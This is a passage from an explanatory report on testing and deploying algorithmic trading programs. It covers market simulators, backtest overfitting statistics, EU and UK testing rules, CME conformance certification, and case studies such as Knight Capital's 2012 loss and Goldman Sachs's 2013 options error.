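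Newer simulators are neural networks that learn from recorded order messages and generate new ones, much as a language model generates text. In *LOB-Bench*, Nagy, Frey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to tell real order books from generated ones and scored it on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The network scored 0.83 against the best simulator, which imitated trading in Alphabet's shares, and about 1 against an older statistical model. The simulators' errors also grew the longer they ran, which is a problem for simulating a sale that lasts all day. *FlowLOB* (2026), which presents a related kind of simulator, nevertheless describes the order books from recent models as difficult to distinguish from real data.

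Resemblance is in any case the wrong test for the fund's purpose. A replay resembles the real market perfectly, because it is a recording, and yet it doesn't react. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, therefore tested how simulators respond to a large order. They compared the response with the square-root law, a pattern that researchers have found in shares, futures and currencies:

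price change = σ × Y × √(Q/V)

Here σ is the share's daily volatility (the typical size of its daily price movement), *Q* is the size of the parent order, *V* is the day's trading volume and *Y* is a constant, for which the benchmark's expected range is 0.5 to 1. If the fund sells 4% of the day's volume in a share with a volatility of 100 basis points, and *Y* is 1, the price moves by 100 × √0.04, or 20 basis points, the same figure that the broker's own formula gave.

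Nigmatulin and colleagues tested five neural market simulators on the shares of five large American companies. They added a parent order, split into 100 child orders, to each simulated market. The child orders made up about 10% of market orders while the parent order was being carried out. The researchers ran every test twice. The new orders traded in the book both times, but the simulator received information about them in only one run, so the difference between the runs measured its reaction.

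All 25 combinations produced a measurable impact, although nobody had trained the simulators to produce one. The simulators were less accurate about how impact grows with order size. In the square-root law, the exponent on *Q/V* is 0.5, so an order four times as large moves the price twice as far. The simulators' exponents ran from 0.63 to 1.21, so the same increase in order size would move the price between 2.4 and 5.4 times as far. Nigmatulin and colleagues call these exponents slightly above the usual value, which is fair at the bottom of the range. At the top, impact grows faster than order size, whereas in real markets it grows more slowly.

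The simulated price also did not recover after the order ended, perhaps because the simulators take account of too few past messages. In real markets, the price typically recovers about a third of the movement within one or two times the length of the sale, and about half by ten times its length. If the broker tuned the slicing program in a simulator like this, pausing to let the price recover would bring no benefit, so the program might sell straight through when a real seller would gain by waiting.

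These results cover five heavily traded shares in one month, and simulators are improving quickly. For now, a simulated market can show whether a program does something absurd after a halt, but it is weak evidence of what a large sale will cost. Partly for this reason, firms then make small pilot trades in the real market.

### How luck produces a good backtest

Even a backtest with accurate costs can mislead if the developers ran it many times and kept the best result. Suppose they try 1,000 versions of the fund's ranking program, varying the measure of a company's value and the holding period, and none has any predictive skill. Some will do well on past data by chance, and the developers will naturally propose the one that did best.

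Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe asset divided by the volatility of those returns. A strategy that beats the safe asset by 10% a year with a volatility of 10% has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1. If a strategy's expected return only matches the safe asset's, its true ratio is zero, but the ratio measured over *y* years varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√*y*, or 0.45 over five years.

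Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how good the best of *N* such strategies will look on average. Measured in standard errors, it is about:

(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

In this formula γ is about 0.577 and e about 2.718, and both are mathematical constants. Φ⁻¹ gives the point on a normal distribution below which a stated share of results falls. With 1,000 versions, the first Φ⁻¹ term is the level that one result in 1,000 exceeds, which is 3.09 standard errors. The second is the level that one in 2,718 exceeds, which is 3.38. The formula is a weighted average of the two:

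0.423 × 3.09 + 0.577 × 3.38 ≈ 3.26

Multiplying by the five-year standard error of 0.45 gives an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.46. The developers were almost certain to find a backtest about this good because they ran many. Someone who saw only the winning backtest, and thought it was the only one run, would calculate that a strategy without skill had about one chance in 1,800 of doing so well.

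The same formula gives the best Sharpe ratio to expect from luck alone for other numbers of trials:

| Versions tried | One year of data | Five years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 |

More data lowers the figure only slowly. The developers would need more than ten years of prices to bring the figure for 1,000 versions down to 1, and the market may have changed a good deal in that time.

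The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but versions of one program rarely are. Bailey and colleagues illustrated this with an artificial share whose price moved at random for about four years. They tested 8,800 trading rules that differed in the day of the month on which they traded, how long they held the share, the loss at which they closed a position, and whether they bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, although there was no pattern to find. The formula gives about 1.9 for 8,800 independent trials, and 1.27 is closer to its result for 100, probably because neighbouring rules made many of the same trades.

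A strategy that did well in a backtest by luck may later lose money. Bailey and colleagues simulated strategies whose gains tended to reverse over time, and found that the better a version had done on the data used to choose it, the worse it did afterwards.

RTS 6 offers little protection here, because none of its four aims for testing requires a strategy to make money.

### Held-out data, records of trials and the deflated Sharpe ratio

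The most familiar remedy is to hold back some data. The developers could choose the best version using the first four years of data, then test it once on the fifth. If they require a result that a strategy without skill would reach only 5% of the time, the ranking program needs a Sharpe ratio of about 1.64 in that year.

A held-out year works as a test only once. If the program fails and the developers adjust it and try the same year again, that year gradually becomes part of the data they are fitting. If they independently test 20 versions without skill at a 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. *FAQs on backtest overfitting*, on the Mathematical Investor website, gives this repeated testing as perhaps the main reason held-out data can't prevent overfitting. One year is also too short to identify real skill reliably. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which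 most funds would be glad to have, would pass the 1.64 test only about a quarter of the time.

A stricter version is to announce the strategy and then wait for new data. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results six months later. Nobody can fit a strategy to prices that do not exist yet. However, half a year of returns is even weaker evidence than a full year's, and the strategy earns nothing while the fund waits.

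A record of every trial addresses the problem more directly because it supplies the *N* in the formula. Bailey and colleagues argued that nobody can assess the risk of overfitting without that number, and complained that researchers almost never reported it. A firm could have its software log each backtest automatically. The log would still miss ideas that a developer had tested at a previous employer or taken from published research, where other people had already discarded the failures. Someone must also decide how many independent trials the logged versions amount to, and that number can be very different from the raw count, as it was for the 8,800 rules.

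With an estimate of *N*, testers can calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado proposed in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014). It compares a strategy's result with the best result to expect from luck, instead of with zero. Suppose the winning version of the ranking program has a Sharpe ratio of 2 over five years. That is about 4.5 standard errors above zero, which looks conclusive, but only 1.2 standard errors above 1.46, the best result to expect from luck. The strategy therefore scores about 89%, short of the 95% that testers usually want. The method depends on an honest count of trials, because if the developers reported only ten, the benchmark would fall to 0.70 and the same strategy would pass easily.

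The deflated ratio also corrects for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. A strategy that earns a little on most days and occasionally loses a great deal can have a misleadingly steady record. However, the correction is calculated from past returns, so it can't account for a kind of loss that has not yet happened. It also doesn't show whether other firms are using the same strategy, which proved important in August 2007.

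Bailey, Borwein and colleagues proposed another check in *The probability of backtest overfitting*. It estimates how often the version that did best on one part of the data does worse than most of the others on the rest. It needs the results of all the versions, including the discarded ones, so it too fails if the developers kept only the best version's results.

### The yearly test of capacity

Under Article 10 of RTS 6, the European Commission also requires firms to run a stress test each year to check that their trading systems and controls, including the kill switch and the pre-trade controls, can withstand heavier activity. The firm tests its systems with twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months, and with twice its highest trading volume in that period. The tests must not affect live trading.

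Article 10 doesn't state whether a firm should measure its peak by the day or by the second. A firm whose busiest day had 20 million messages could test with twice that number, spreading 40 million evenly over an eight-and-a-half-hour day at about 1,300 a second. If its busiest second had brought 10,000 messages, it could pass this test and still fail in the next burst. ESMA regards the message test as relatively simple, but accepts that the full cycle, from generating an order to processing the completed trade, is harder to test. For the full cycle, it asks firms for evidence that gives reasonable assurance.

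Capacity affects how a program trades, because late confirmations from an overloaded system could make the slicing program sell the same shares twice. But the test measures how much the system can process, not whether its orders are sensible. The 24,000-share order after the halt is a single message, and doubling the traffic around it would not make the mistake easier to detect. A system that could send twice as many harmful orders without slowing down would pass. Article 10 mentions market stress as well as order flow, but both tests it prescribes measure volume. Whether the program behaves well in a stressed market has to be tested in the simulations that firms run before release.

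### What the FCA found in 2025

The FCA found that these simulations varied widely among the ten trading firms in its 2025 review. The best firms chose past periods of market stress, added new ones soon after they occurred, and ran simulations regularly instead of only before a release. Some others ran tests without a formal written procedure. Some firms focused their testing on whether an algorithm worked properly and gave more thought to conduct, such as the risk of market abuse, in their surveillance of completed trades. At those firms, an algorithm that ran smoothly but misled other traders could pass its simulation and be caught only after it had traded with them.

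## What does a conformance test with an exchange prove?

A conformance test checks only the messages a program exchanges with a venue, whereas a simulation tests how the program trades. A pass is good evidence that the program can send, change and cancel orders and recover after losing its connection, but a program that buys when it should sell can also pass.

### One exchange's script

CME Group, which runs large futures exchanges in the United States, publishes the script for its conformance test. Every client system that sends orders through CME's iLink connection or processes CME's market data must be certified with a testing tool called AutoCert+ (CME Group, *AutoCert+ Access*, 2025).

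Suppose the broker adapts the slicing program to sell futures on CME. CME Group's *AutoCert+ iLink User Manual* (2024) describes each step. The broker's tester first answers questions about the system and the products it trades, and the answers determine which cases are compulsory. The tester then works through the cases in an environment that CME reserves for certification. These are some of them:

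| Stage | What happens | A fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Logon | The system opens a session with a unique identifier and adjusts its message numbers to match CME's | The system reuses an old identifier |
| New order and amendment | The system sends an order for more than 100 contracts, part of it trades, and the system raises the quantity. It then tries to cut the quantity by two, but the order trades in full and CME refuses the change | The system records the cut as successful and miscounts its sales |
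| Cancellation | The system sends an order, cancels it and processes CME's confirmation | The system treats the cancelled order as still open |
| Rejection | CME refuses some orders, then refuses requests to cancel or amend others | The system assumes that an order has gone when it is still live |
| Lost connection | The agreed interval between messages runs out. The system sends another message and then ends the session | The system keeps waiting and can't tell which orders are open |

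The script also covers missed messages. Both sides number their messages, so a system that receives message 100 and then message 103 can detect that it has missed two and ask CME to resend them. In one test, the system detects a new gap while it is still recovering from the last one. In another, new messages arrive among the resent ones.

Sometimes CME misses messages from the system. In one case in the script, the system resends the missing orders, and in another it tells CME to skip them. The test shows that the system can do either, but not that it would choose well in live trading, where the right choice depends on whether the broker still wants those orders. If the price has fallen sharply in the meantime, resending them could be a mistake.

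For many steps, the tester clicks Yes or No to report whether the system processed a message, so the result depends partly on the firm's own account. Other steps provide better evidence because the tester has to enter a value, such as the price of a trade or the quantity left to trade. A system that had misread the message would probably produce the wrong number. If the tester enters a wrong answer, they must start that test case again.

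A conformance test has a modest aim, which CME Group's *Client Application Testing and Certification* describes as reliable messaging and processing and the ability to recover from abnormal events.

### When RTS 6 requires a test

CME's certification is its own requirement. In Article 6 of RTS 6, the European Commission requires firms to run conformance tests with the venues they use. A firm must test on any of these occasions:

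- It accesses the venue as a member.
- It first connects through sponsored access, in which a client sends orders under a member's identifier without passing them through the member's systems.
- The venue makes a material change to its systems.
- The firm is about to release or materially update an algorithm.

A client with direct market access, whose orders pass through the member's systems, tests with those systems instead. It must do so before first using them, before releasing or materially updating an algorithm, and when a material change affects its access.

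A desk that made forty material updates a year to a program on five venues would have to run 200 of these tests. ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021) records a suggestion from respondents to its consultation that firms should not have to test with the venue when an algorithm reaches it through a trading gateway. That is reasonable if the gateway writes and reads every message, but less so if the algorithm decides what to do when a confirmation is late, because a test of the gateway alone would miss a fault in that decision.

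Under Article 6, the test must verify that the basic elements of the system or algorithm work correctly and meet the venue's requirements. It checks whether the algorithm interacts as intended with the venue's matching logic, the rules for pairing buyers with sellers. An algorithm would fail if it was meant to leave an order waiting in the book but used an order type that the venue cancels unless it trades at once. The test also checks whether the algorithm adequately processes the data it downloads from the venue. An algorithm would fail if it read prices in pence as prices in pounds.

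### A program that buys when it should sell

Suppose the fund holds 1,000 futures contracts and wants to hold none. The adapted program calculates the gap between the target and the current position. It buys if the gap is positive and sells if it is negative. A developer writes the subtraction the wrong way round:

```
gap = target - position     (correct)
gap = position - target     (reversed)
```

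With the correct line, the gap is −1,000, so the program sells two contracts a minute and the fund holds none after 500 minutes. With the reversed line, the gap is +1,000, so the program buys two contracts a minute. Each purchase widens the gap, so the program never finishes. After 500 minutes, the fund holds 2,000 contracts.

This program would pass the cases described above. In the amendment case, the script specifies an order of more than 100 contracts but not whether to buy or sell. The program sends a well-formed order to buy, CME supplies the orders needed to fill it, and the tester reports the correct price and remaining quantity. The program can also cancel orders, handle rejections and recover missed messages, because none of these depends on why it is trading.

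A faulty line of code might not run during a conformance test. The test script fixes the type of order and often its size, so a firm could complete the test cases with the part of the program that chooses orders switched off. The version that passes may also differ from the one that will trade. Respondents told ESMA that they sometimes had to create special versions of their software just for certification, which they said defeated its purpose.

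Article 6 requires a program to interact with the matching logic "as intended". That phrase concerns how the program's orders meet other orders in the venue's book, and the orders of a program that buys when it should sell do so normally. A supervisor could argue that buying by mistake is not "as intended", but the venue couldn't check for the mistake, because only the firm has the fund's instruction to sell and the program's specification.

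### The separate duty to test for disorderly trading

RTS 7, the EU regulation on trading venues, also requires a check on how algorithms behave. Members must certify to the venue that they have tested their algorithms to avoid disorderly trading, and the venue must give them an environment for such tests. Each firm decides how to test and signs its own certificate, whereas in India exchanges supervise the testing of retail algorithms.

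A certificate about disorder still leaves out some faults. The table compares the two faulty programs:

| Check | Reversed sign | Uncapped catch-up rule |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance test | Passes | Passes |
| Test for disorderly trading | Probably passes, because buying two contracts a minute would hardly disturb a busy market | Fails if the testers stage a trading halt |
| Test for unintended behaviour, under Article 5(4) of RTS 6 | Fails once someone compares its trades with the instruction | Fails if the specification caps the order size |

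The certificate is also vague, because firms and venues have no detailed definition of disorderly trading to work from. ESMA proposed defining it as a market in which fair, orderly and transparent execution is compromised, but few respondents supported this. Some said the definition added nothing to the existing wording, and others said no definition could suit every kind of market. ESMA agreed not to define the term, since a definition might miss risks from new kinds of algorithm. It proposed that RTS 6 should list outcomes that tests must ensure, such as not contributing to excess volatility, and let firms choose the methods. Without such a list, one firm can certify after simulating a crash and a trading halt, and another after replaying a quiet week.

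In the UK, the FCA's *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026) proposes moving these duties, set out in RTS 7, to a new chapter of the FCA Handbook, MAR 16, with only minor drafting changes, and then revoking the regulation. Comments closed on 16 October 2026, and the FCA aims to publish its final decision in the first half of 2027.

The new chapter would also include guidance on outages, when a venue's own systems fail. The FCA suggests that each venue publish a plan covering how it treats unexecuted orders and how much notice it gives before reopening. Developers could use the plan to check whether the venue cancels open orders in an outage, and test that the slicing program counts its sales correctly afterwards.

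### How far firms use and trust venues' test environments

Respondents to ESMA's consultation reported generally good experience with test environments, but most wanted some improvements, such as making them more representative of the live market and easier to access. Some complained that venues charged for access, which could discourage testing. Others found certification tests too complex, too slow and poorly focused.

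Several respondents defended the existing rules by pointing out that algorithmic trading firms had caused no major problems in the volatile markets of the COVID-19 crisis. This is weak evidence for the tests, because order limits and trading halts also protected the market. Many respondents would also have had to pay for stricter testing.

Some wanted test and live systems to be less strictly separated. A test closer to the live market would be more realistic, but ESMA still saw risks in experimenting with new algorithms there.

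There is less evidence on how much firms use venues' test environments. ESMA proposed that firms report which environment they used to test each algorithm, partly so that supervisors could see how much venues' environments were used. It dropped the idea after respondents objected that the extra information would complicate the yearly self-assessment and be of little use. In its 2025 review, the FCA found that most of the firms ran simulations in their own environments, which suggests that they used venues' systems mainly for conformance tests.

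In CME's certification environment, the order book is empty at the start of each case, and CME adds whatever orders are needed to complete a trade. This makes the test easy to repeat, but a broker would learn nothing from it about how other traders might react to a fund's sale.

### Why a pass means different things at different venues

Most of the firms in the FCA's review complied with Article 6, but some said that conformance procedures differed significantly between venues. Four years earlier, respondents had told ESMA the same thing and added that the differences led to different results. CME even has a separate script for one of its own gateways, set out in its *AutoCert+ iLink 3.x (External Binary) for Convenience Gateway User Manual* (2024).

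A sign-off file that records only "conformance test passed" is of little use to the person who authorises the release. They need to know which venue and version the test covered, which cases the tester ran and whether the venue has changed its systems since. The FCA found that some firms had clearly defined when they needed to test and looked ahead for changes that would require it. Some also ran many more tests than the venue required. The broker could also go beyond the venue's requirements by adding a case in which a confirmation arrives after the program has tried to cancel the order.

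### A fault that the test would catch

One of CME's cases checks for an endless loop. The system sends three orders for 850 contracts each, and CME's trade reports leave a gap of more than 2,500 messages, the most that the script allows in one request. Suppose the slicing program has missed 2,550 messages, asks for all of them at once and is refused. If the developers wrote it to repeat any failed request, it will send the same request forever. A correct program would ask for 2,500 messages and then for the other 50.

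In live trading, the faulty program would send the exchange repeated requests without determining which of its orders had traded. If it treated them all as untraded, it might sell the same contracts again. The fault could stay hidden for months, because the program would work normally until it missed an unusually large number of messages.

The firm's other tests could easily miss this. A backtest exchanges no messages with CME, so none can be lost. A simulator could imitate lost messages, but developers who had misunderstood CME's limit might build the same mistake into the simulator, and the program would pass. CME's test system follows CME's actual rules, so it would expose the mistake.

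## How do approved systems go wrong when they are deployed?

After sign-off, staff still have to install the release on the live machines and give it the right settings and data. A mistake at this stage can put an untested, unapproved program into the market. The best-documented example is Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012, Knight lost more than $460 million on trades that its order router made in 45 minutes.

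The fullest account is the SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

### An abandoned function in the router

Knight's router, called SMARS, did much the same job as the slicing program, and it accounted for at least 1% of trading in American listed shares. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares that its child orders had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In outline, it worked like this:

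```
while traded < parent_order:
    send(child_order)
    traded = traded + shares_just_traded
```

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the live servers, where an order could still start it. In 2005 the firm moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code for use in another application. In the outline, that is like taking the last line out of the loop, so `traded` never rises and the program keeps sending child orders until someone stops it. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move, and the fault did no harm for seven years because no order used the function.

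In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders. The SEC had approved it on 3 July, and it was due to open on 1 August. Knight's developers wrote new code to replace Power Peg in the router and reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker that had switched Power Peg on. An order with the flag set to yes would now run the new code, provided Knight had removed Power Peg from every server.

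### One server out of eight

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers, a few at a time over successive days, but a technician failed to copy it to one of them. No second technician checked the work, no written procedure required a check, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still had the Power Peg code. Installing the code in stages gave Knight little protection because the exchange's scheme had not yet opened, so the new code probably had no real orders to handle.

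The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when some early orders for the scheme reached the router. One of Knight's internal systems began sending automatic emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. Reading one might have led staff to suspect a problem, because Knight had abandoned the Power Peg function nine years earlier.

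When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which sent child orders without counting what had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this to the router. From 212 customer orders, the router produced about 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 companies' shares, or roughly 1,500 a second.

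Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in another 74. Its trading also moved prices. In 37 of the companies, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during those 45 minutes and the share price moved by more than 10%. Other investors trading then got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

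### The rollback that spread the fault

Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology staff looked for the cause while the router went on trading. At one point they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made the accident worse, because an order with the flag set to yes now started Power Peg on those servers too:

| Stage | Seven servers ran | Eighth server ran |
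|---|---|---|
| After the faulty installation | The new code | Power Peg |
| After staff uninstalled the new code | Power Peg | Power Peg |

The earlier version was safe only while no order carried the flag, but the staff may have assumed it was safe because it had run for years without trouble. The rollback restored the old code but left the flag on incoming orders, which that code could not handle. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the trading whatever the cause, and the SEC faulted Knight for giving its staff no clear guidance on when to do that.

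### Limits that could not block an order

Knight put the unwanted positions in a holding account called the 33 Account, which had a $2 million limit. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion. At the morning's average pace, they would have passed the limit in less than a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop orders.

The firm relied instead on people watching a monitoring system called PMON. It showed positions only after the trades were made, sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so users had to memorize them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account when the market opened, but couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account collected positions from several sources.

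Knight did cap the price of each order at 9.5% from the best price available when the order arrived. The cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, including the 212 orders. Even if it had applied, it would not have limited the number of orders at ordinary prices.

Knight's router needed a control that compared the orders it sent with the orders it received. For a customer order of 1,000 shares, this control would have blocked any child order that took the total above 1,000. Knight's other systems checked customers' orders before they reached the router, but the fault was in the router itself.

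Knight had reviewed its controls under the SEC's market access rule a year earlier and concluded that they complied. Its compliance department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. This couldn't reveal a missing control, and nobody considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive's March 2012 certificate was also defective, because it mistakenly certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied.

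Knight had also had a warning in October 2011. One Monday morning, a desk's system was still using test data from a weekend disaster recovery exercise to produce price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added the test data to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

In the settlement, Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's loss, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason to check their servers.

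### Which check could have stopped the accident?

Several ordinary checks could each have prevented the accident or ended it early:

| What went wrong | Check that could have caught it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Power Peg stayed on the live servers after 2003 | Code review | A reviewer could have asked for its removal |
| Knight moved the counter in 2005 | Testing | A retest of Power Peg would have shown that it no longer stopped |
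| Developers reused the flag in 2012 | Code review | A reviewer could have asked for a new flag, which old code would not recognise |
| A technician missed the eighth server | Deployment check | A second person could have compared the eight servers |
| Staff ignored 97 emails | Monitoring | An alert could have gone to someone able to delay the launch |
| The router sent far more than customers ordered | Live limit | A check on outgoing orders would have blocked the excess |
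| Staff uninstalled the new code during trading | Incident procedure | A rule to disconnect the router first would have ended the trading |

More tests of the new code would not have helped, because the code worked on all seven servers that had it. Even if the person who approved the release had excellent evidence about the new code, that evidence would not have applied to the eighth server, which was not running it.

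The SEC concluded that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have averted the accident. I find that convincing, because the second technician would only have had to compare eight machines. But a firm deciding where to spend its effort before anything has gone wrong doesn't know which mistake to expect, so it would get more from a limit on outgoing orders. The limit would not have prevented the mistake, but it could have reduced the $460 million loss to a small one.

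### Goldman Sachs and the lifted circuit breakers

Goldman Sachs had automatic limits in place, but an employee lifted them. On 20 August 2013, the bank mistakenly sent about 16,000 orders for options to American exchanges in less than an hour, according to the SEC (2015). An option is a right to buy or sell shares at a set price, and each contract covered 100 shares.

Goldman's mistaken orders came from its axes, which were lists of trades it was willing to make with clients. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* explains that a matching engine held the axes and sent one to an exchange only after pairing it with a client's order. Goldman reconfigured its software to take over some client services from an affiliated broker. The new configuration turned unpaired axes into live orders, each priced at $1.

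The SEC found that the employee who configured the software did not fully understand how the new order flow worked, and that nobody adequately reviewed his work before it went live (National Law Review, *Bridging the Week*, 2015). A reviewer who read only the changed settings might also have missed the error, because its effect depended on how the matching engine and the router interacted.

Goldman's price checks allowed much wider ranges before the market opened than during the day. The SEC found that the daytime ranges would have intercepted thousands of the $1 orders.

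Goldman also had circuit breakers that cut off outgoing options orders when the rate of messages passed a set level. The breakers worked, but an employee in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems, lifted the blocks several times. He believed he had the authority to do so, and nobody objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). The SEC found that Goldman had not properly circulated its policy on the breakers and that the staff responsible did not fully understand it. When a breaker trips on a busy morning, the employee monitoring it may think it is blocking legitimate client orders. He is likely to lift the block unless the policy requires him to find the cause first.

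Goldman stopped creating the orders before the open and began cancelling those it had sent, but about 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the opening. The bank could have lost $500 million. The exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices under their rules on clearly erroneous trades, and Goldman lost about $38 million. Better Markets' *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* (2013) reproduces a Reuters report in which an unnamed source said that cancellations on two New York options exchanges covered roughly 80% of the erroneous contracts. The exchanges' rules therefore saved Goldman far more than its own controls did. Knight lost more than twelve times as much as Goldman on its unintended trades.

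Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also criticised Goldman for calculating how much of its capital limit it was using only every 30 minutes, and for having no automatic way to stop orders that would exceed the limit, though this weakness had played no part in the accident. Knight's accident lasted 45 minutes, so a calculation like Goldman's would have run only once or twice during it.

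According to the commentary in the National Law Review, Goldman could have argued, had it not settled, that its procedures were reasonable but imperfect and that a few employees had departed from them. The commentary also warns that regulators may call a procedure unreasonable simply because an accident followed. The warning is fair, since few procedures can anticipate every misunderstanding between one employee and two complex systems. But it doesn't excuse the price checks, because Goldman already used tighter ranges every day after the open.

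### Three limits that failed at Infinium

A written testing procedure has no effect if a developer can run a program without following it. Infinium Capital Management, a trading firm in Chicago, had a three-phase procedure for new algorithms that included simulated trading and six to eight weeks of backtesting. On 3 February 2010 it ran an algorithm in the live market after one to two hours of backtesting, according to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011) against the firm. The developer had finished the final version the night before.

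The algorithm traded shares in an exchange-traded fund against crude oil futures. The International Business Times' *High-frequency firm fined for trading malfunctions* identifies the fund as the United States Oil Fund. A mistake in the configuration file swapped the two products. In about three seconds, the algorithm sent 6,767 orders to buy one futures contract each, and 4,612 of them traded within 24 seconds of the start. Each contract covers 1,000 barrels, so Infinium had bought futures on about $355 million of oil.

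Infinium had three automatic limits that might have stopped the algorithm. The limit on order size had no effect because every order was for a single contract. Another limit restricted the total quantity the algorithm could buy or sell, but Infinium had set it for the fund's shares, so the swap of products that caused the wrong trades also made this limit ineffective. For example, if the limit were 5,000 and a share in the fund cost $40, it would have stopped the algorithm after $200,000 of shares, but only after about $385 million of oil contracts.

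The developer was relying on a third limit, which should have stopped trading when the firm completed ten or more trades a second. The algorithm averaged about 190 a second. The limit had worked many times before but failed that day, according to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011) against the developer.

CME fined Infinium $350,000 for this accident and for letting one employee enter orders under another's identifier while reducing the position. It fined the developer $50,000 and suspended his trading for 25 business days. He was responsible for the trades and had chosen to test in a live market, though CME accepted that he was not responsible for the limit that failed. Infinium lost about a million dollars, according to the International Business Times' *High-frequency oil trader fined for runaway trades*.

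The purchases probably also moved the price of oil. Finextra's *HFT firm's faulty algo blamed for oil price surge* reported that the fault was thought to have caused a sudden rise of a dollar a barrel. Infinium's purchase prices rose from $76.67 to as much as $77.45, so most of that rise happened while it was buying.

### A known fault that Infinium left running

Infinium had also left a program running after discovering that it was faulty. On 7 October 2009, one of its trading systems sent erroneous orders. The firm told its traders verbally to disable the faulty function until it had rebuilt the software, but took no other step to correct or disable the function.

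Three weeks later the system malfunctioned again. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011) describes an order to sell 136 futures contracts on the Nasdaq 100, an index of American shares. The system repeatedly raised the order's quantity and lowered its price to the best available bid. Within four seconds the order had grown to 1,086 contracts and sold in full. The system then sent about 55 more orders, and within a few more seconds it had sold 6,958 contracts in all.

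CME fined Infinium $500,000, more than it did for the oil accident. The larger fine makes sense because the firm already knew about the fault. The spoken instruction worked only if every trader remembered it, and a developer could have removed the function or blocked it on the server instead.

### Everbright and HanMag

Two Asian brokers had similar accidents in 2013. On 16 August, a trader at the Chinese firm Everbright Securities used a function that, much like the slicing program's catch-up rule, resent orders that had not traded. A fault in the function generated thousands of unintended orders to buy about 23 billion yuan of shares. Orders worth about 7 billion yuan traded, and Shanghai's main share index rose by more than 5% within minutes.

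On 12 December, a wrong value in a pricing setting caused an options program at HanMag Securities, a small South Korean broker, to trade at prices far from the market. HanMag lost about 46 billion won, more than it could pay, and went out of business. The program ran as coded, so testing it with the correct value would not have revealed a problem.

### Shared code and unwatched venues

A firm can also review every change its own staff make to a program and still miss changes made by others who share the code. Latour, an American high-frequency trading firm, shared code with its affiliate Tower. Tower employees changed that code, which caused Latour's orders to lose an instruction that sent them to particular exchanges, according to JD Supra. Latour had to send orders to those exchanges to comply with rules that protect the best displayed prices, so the change put it in breach. The SEC also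 found that the firm had failed to keep direct and exclusive control of its own system.

The systems that monitor trading can go wrong in the same way. In 2021 the American bank JPMorgan was connecting to a new exchange when it discovered that its surveillance of trading on several venues was not working properly. A wider review found gaps affecting at least 30 venues around the world, some dating back to 2014 or earlier, according to the CFTC (2024). Such faults are harder to notice than unintended orders, which cause losses, because a monitoring system that receives no data from an exchange raises no alarms.

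### What the firm had checked and what was running

In most of these accidents, the program that traded differed from the one the firm had checked or thought it was running. The difference could be in the version, the settings or the input:

| Accident | What the firm had checked or expected | What was running | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, October 2011 | Quotes based on market data | Quotes based on old test data | Input |
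| Knight, August 2012 | New code on eight servers | Power Peg on one server, and later on all eight | Version |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2013 | Offers that stayed inside the bank until matched | Live orders priced at $1 | Settings |
| Infinium, October 2009 | A system with the faulty function disabled | The same system with the function still on | Settings |
| Infinium, February 2010 | A program with weeks of backtesting | A version from the night before, with two products swapped | Version and settings |

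These accidents were large enough to draw the attention of a regulator or an exchange. Firms also find installation mistakes before the market opens, or lose a few thousand dollars and fix them without telling anyone, so these cases show how deployment fails but can't be used to estimate how often.

A firm can check for some of these differences automatically. At sign-off, it can calculate a fingerprint of the approved files, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. Each server can then check its own files against the fingerprint before it trades. Knight's eighth server would have failed this check. Infinium's late version would also have failed if the firm approved fingerprints only after backtesting was complete.

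The check would not have caught Knight's test data, because the program was correct and only its input was wrong. It would not have stopped Goldman's accident either, because the employee installed the faulty settings he meant to install. If his manager had approved them, every server would have matched the approved version. To prevent that accident, Goldman needed a reviewer who understood how the two systems worked together, or a price check that rejected the $1 orders.

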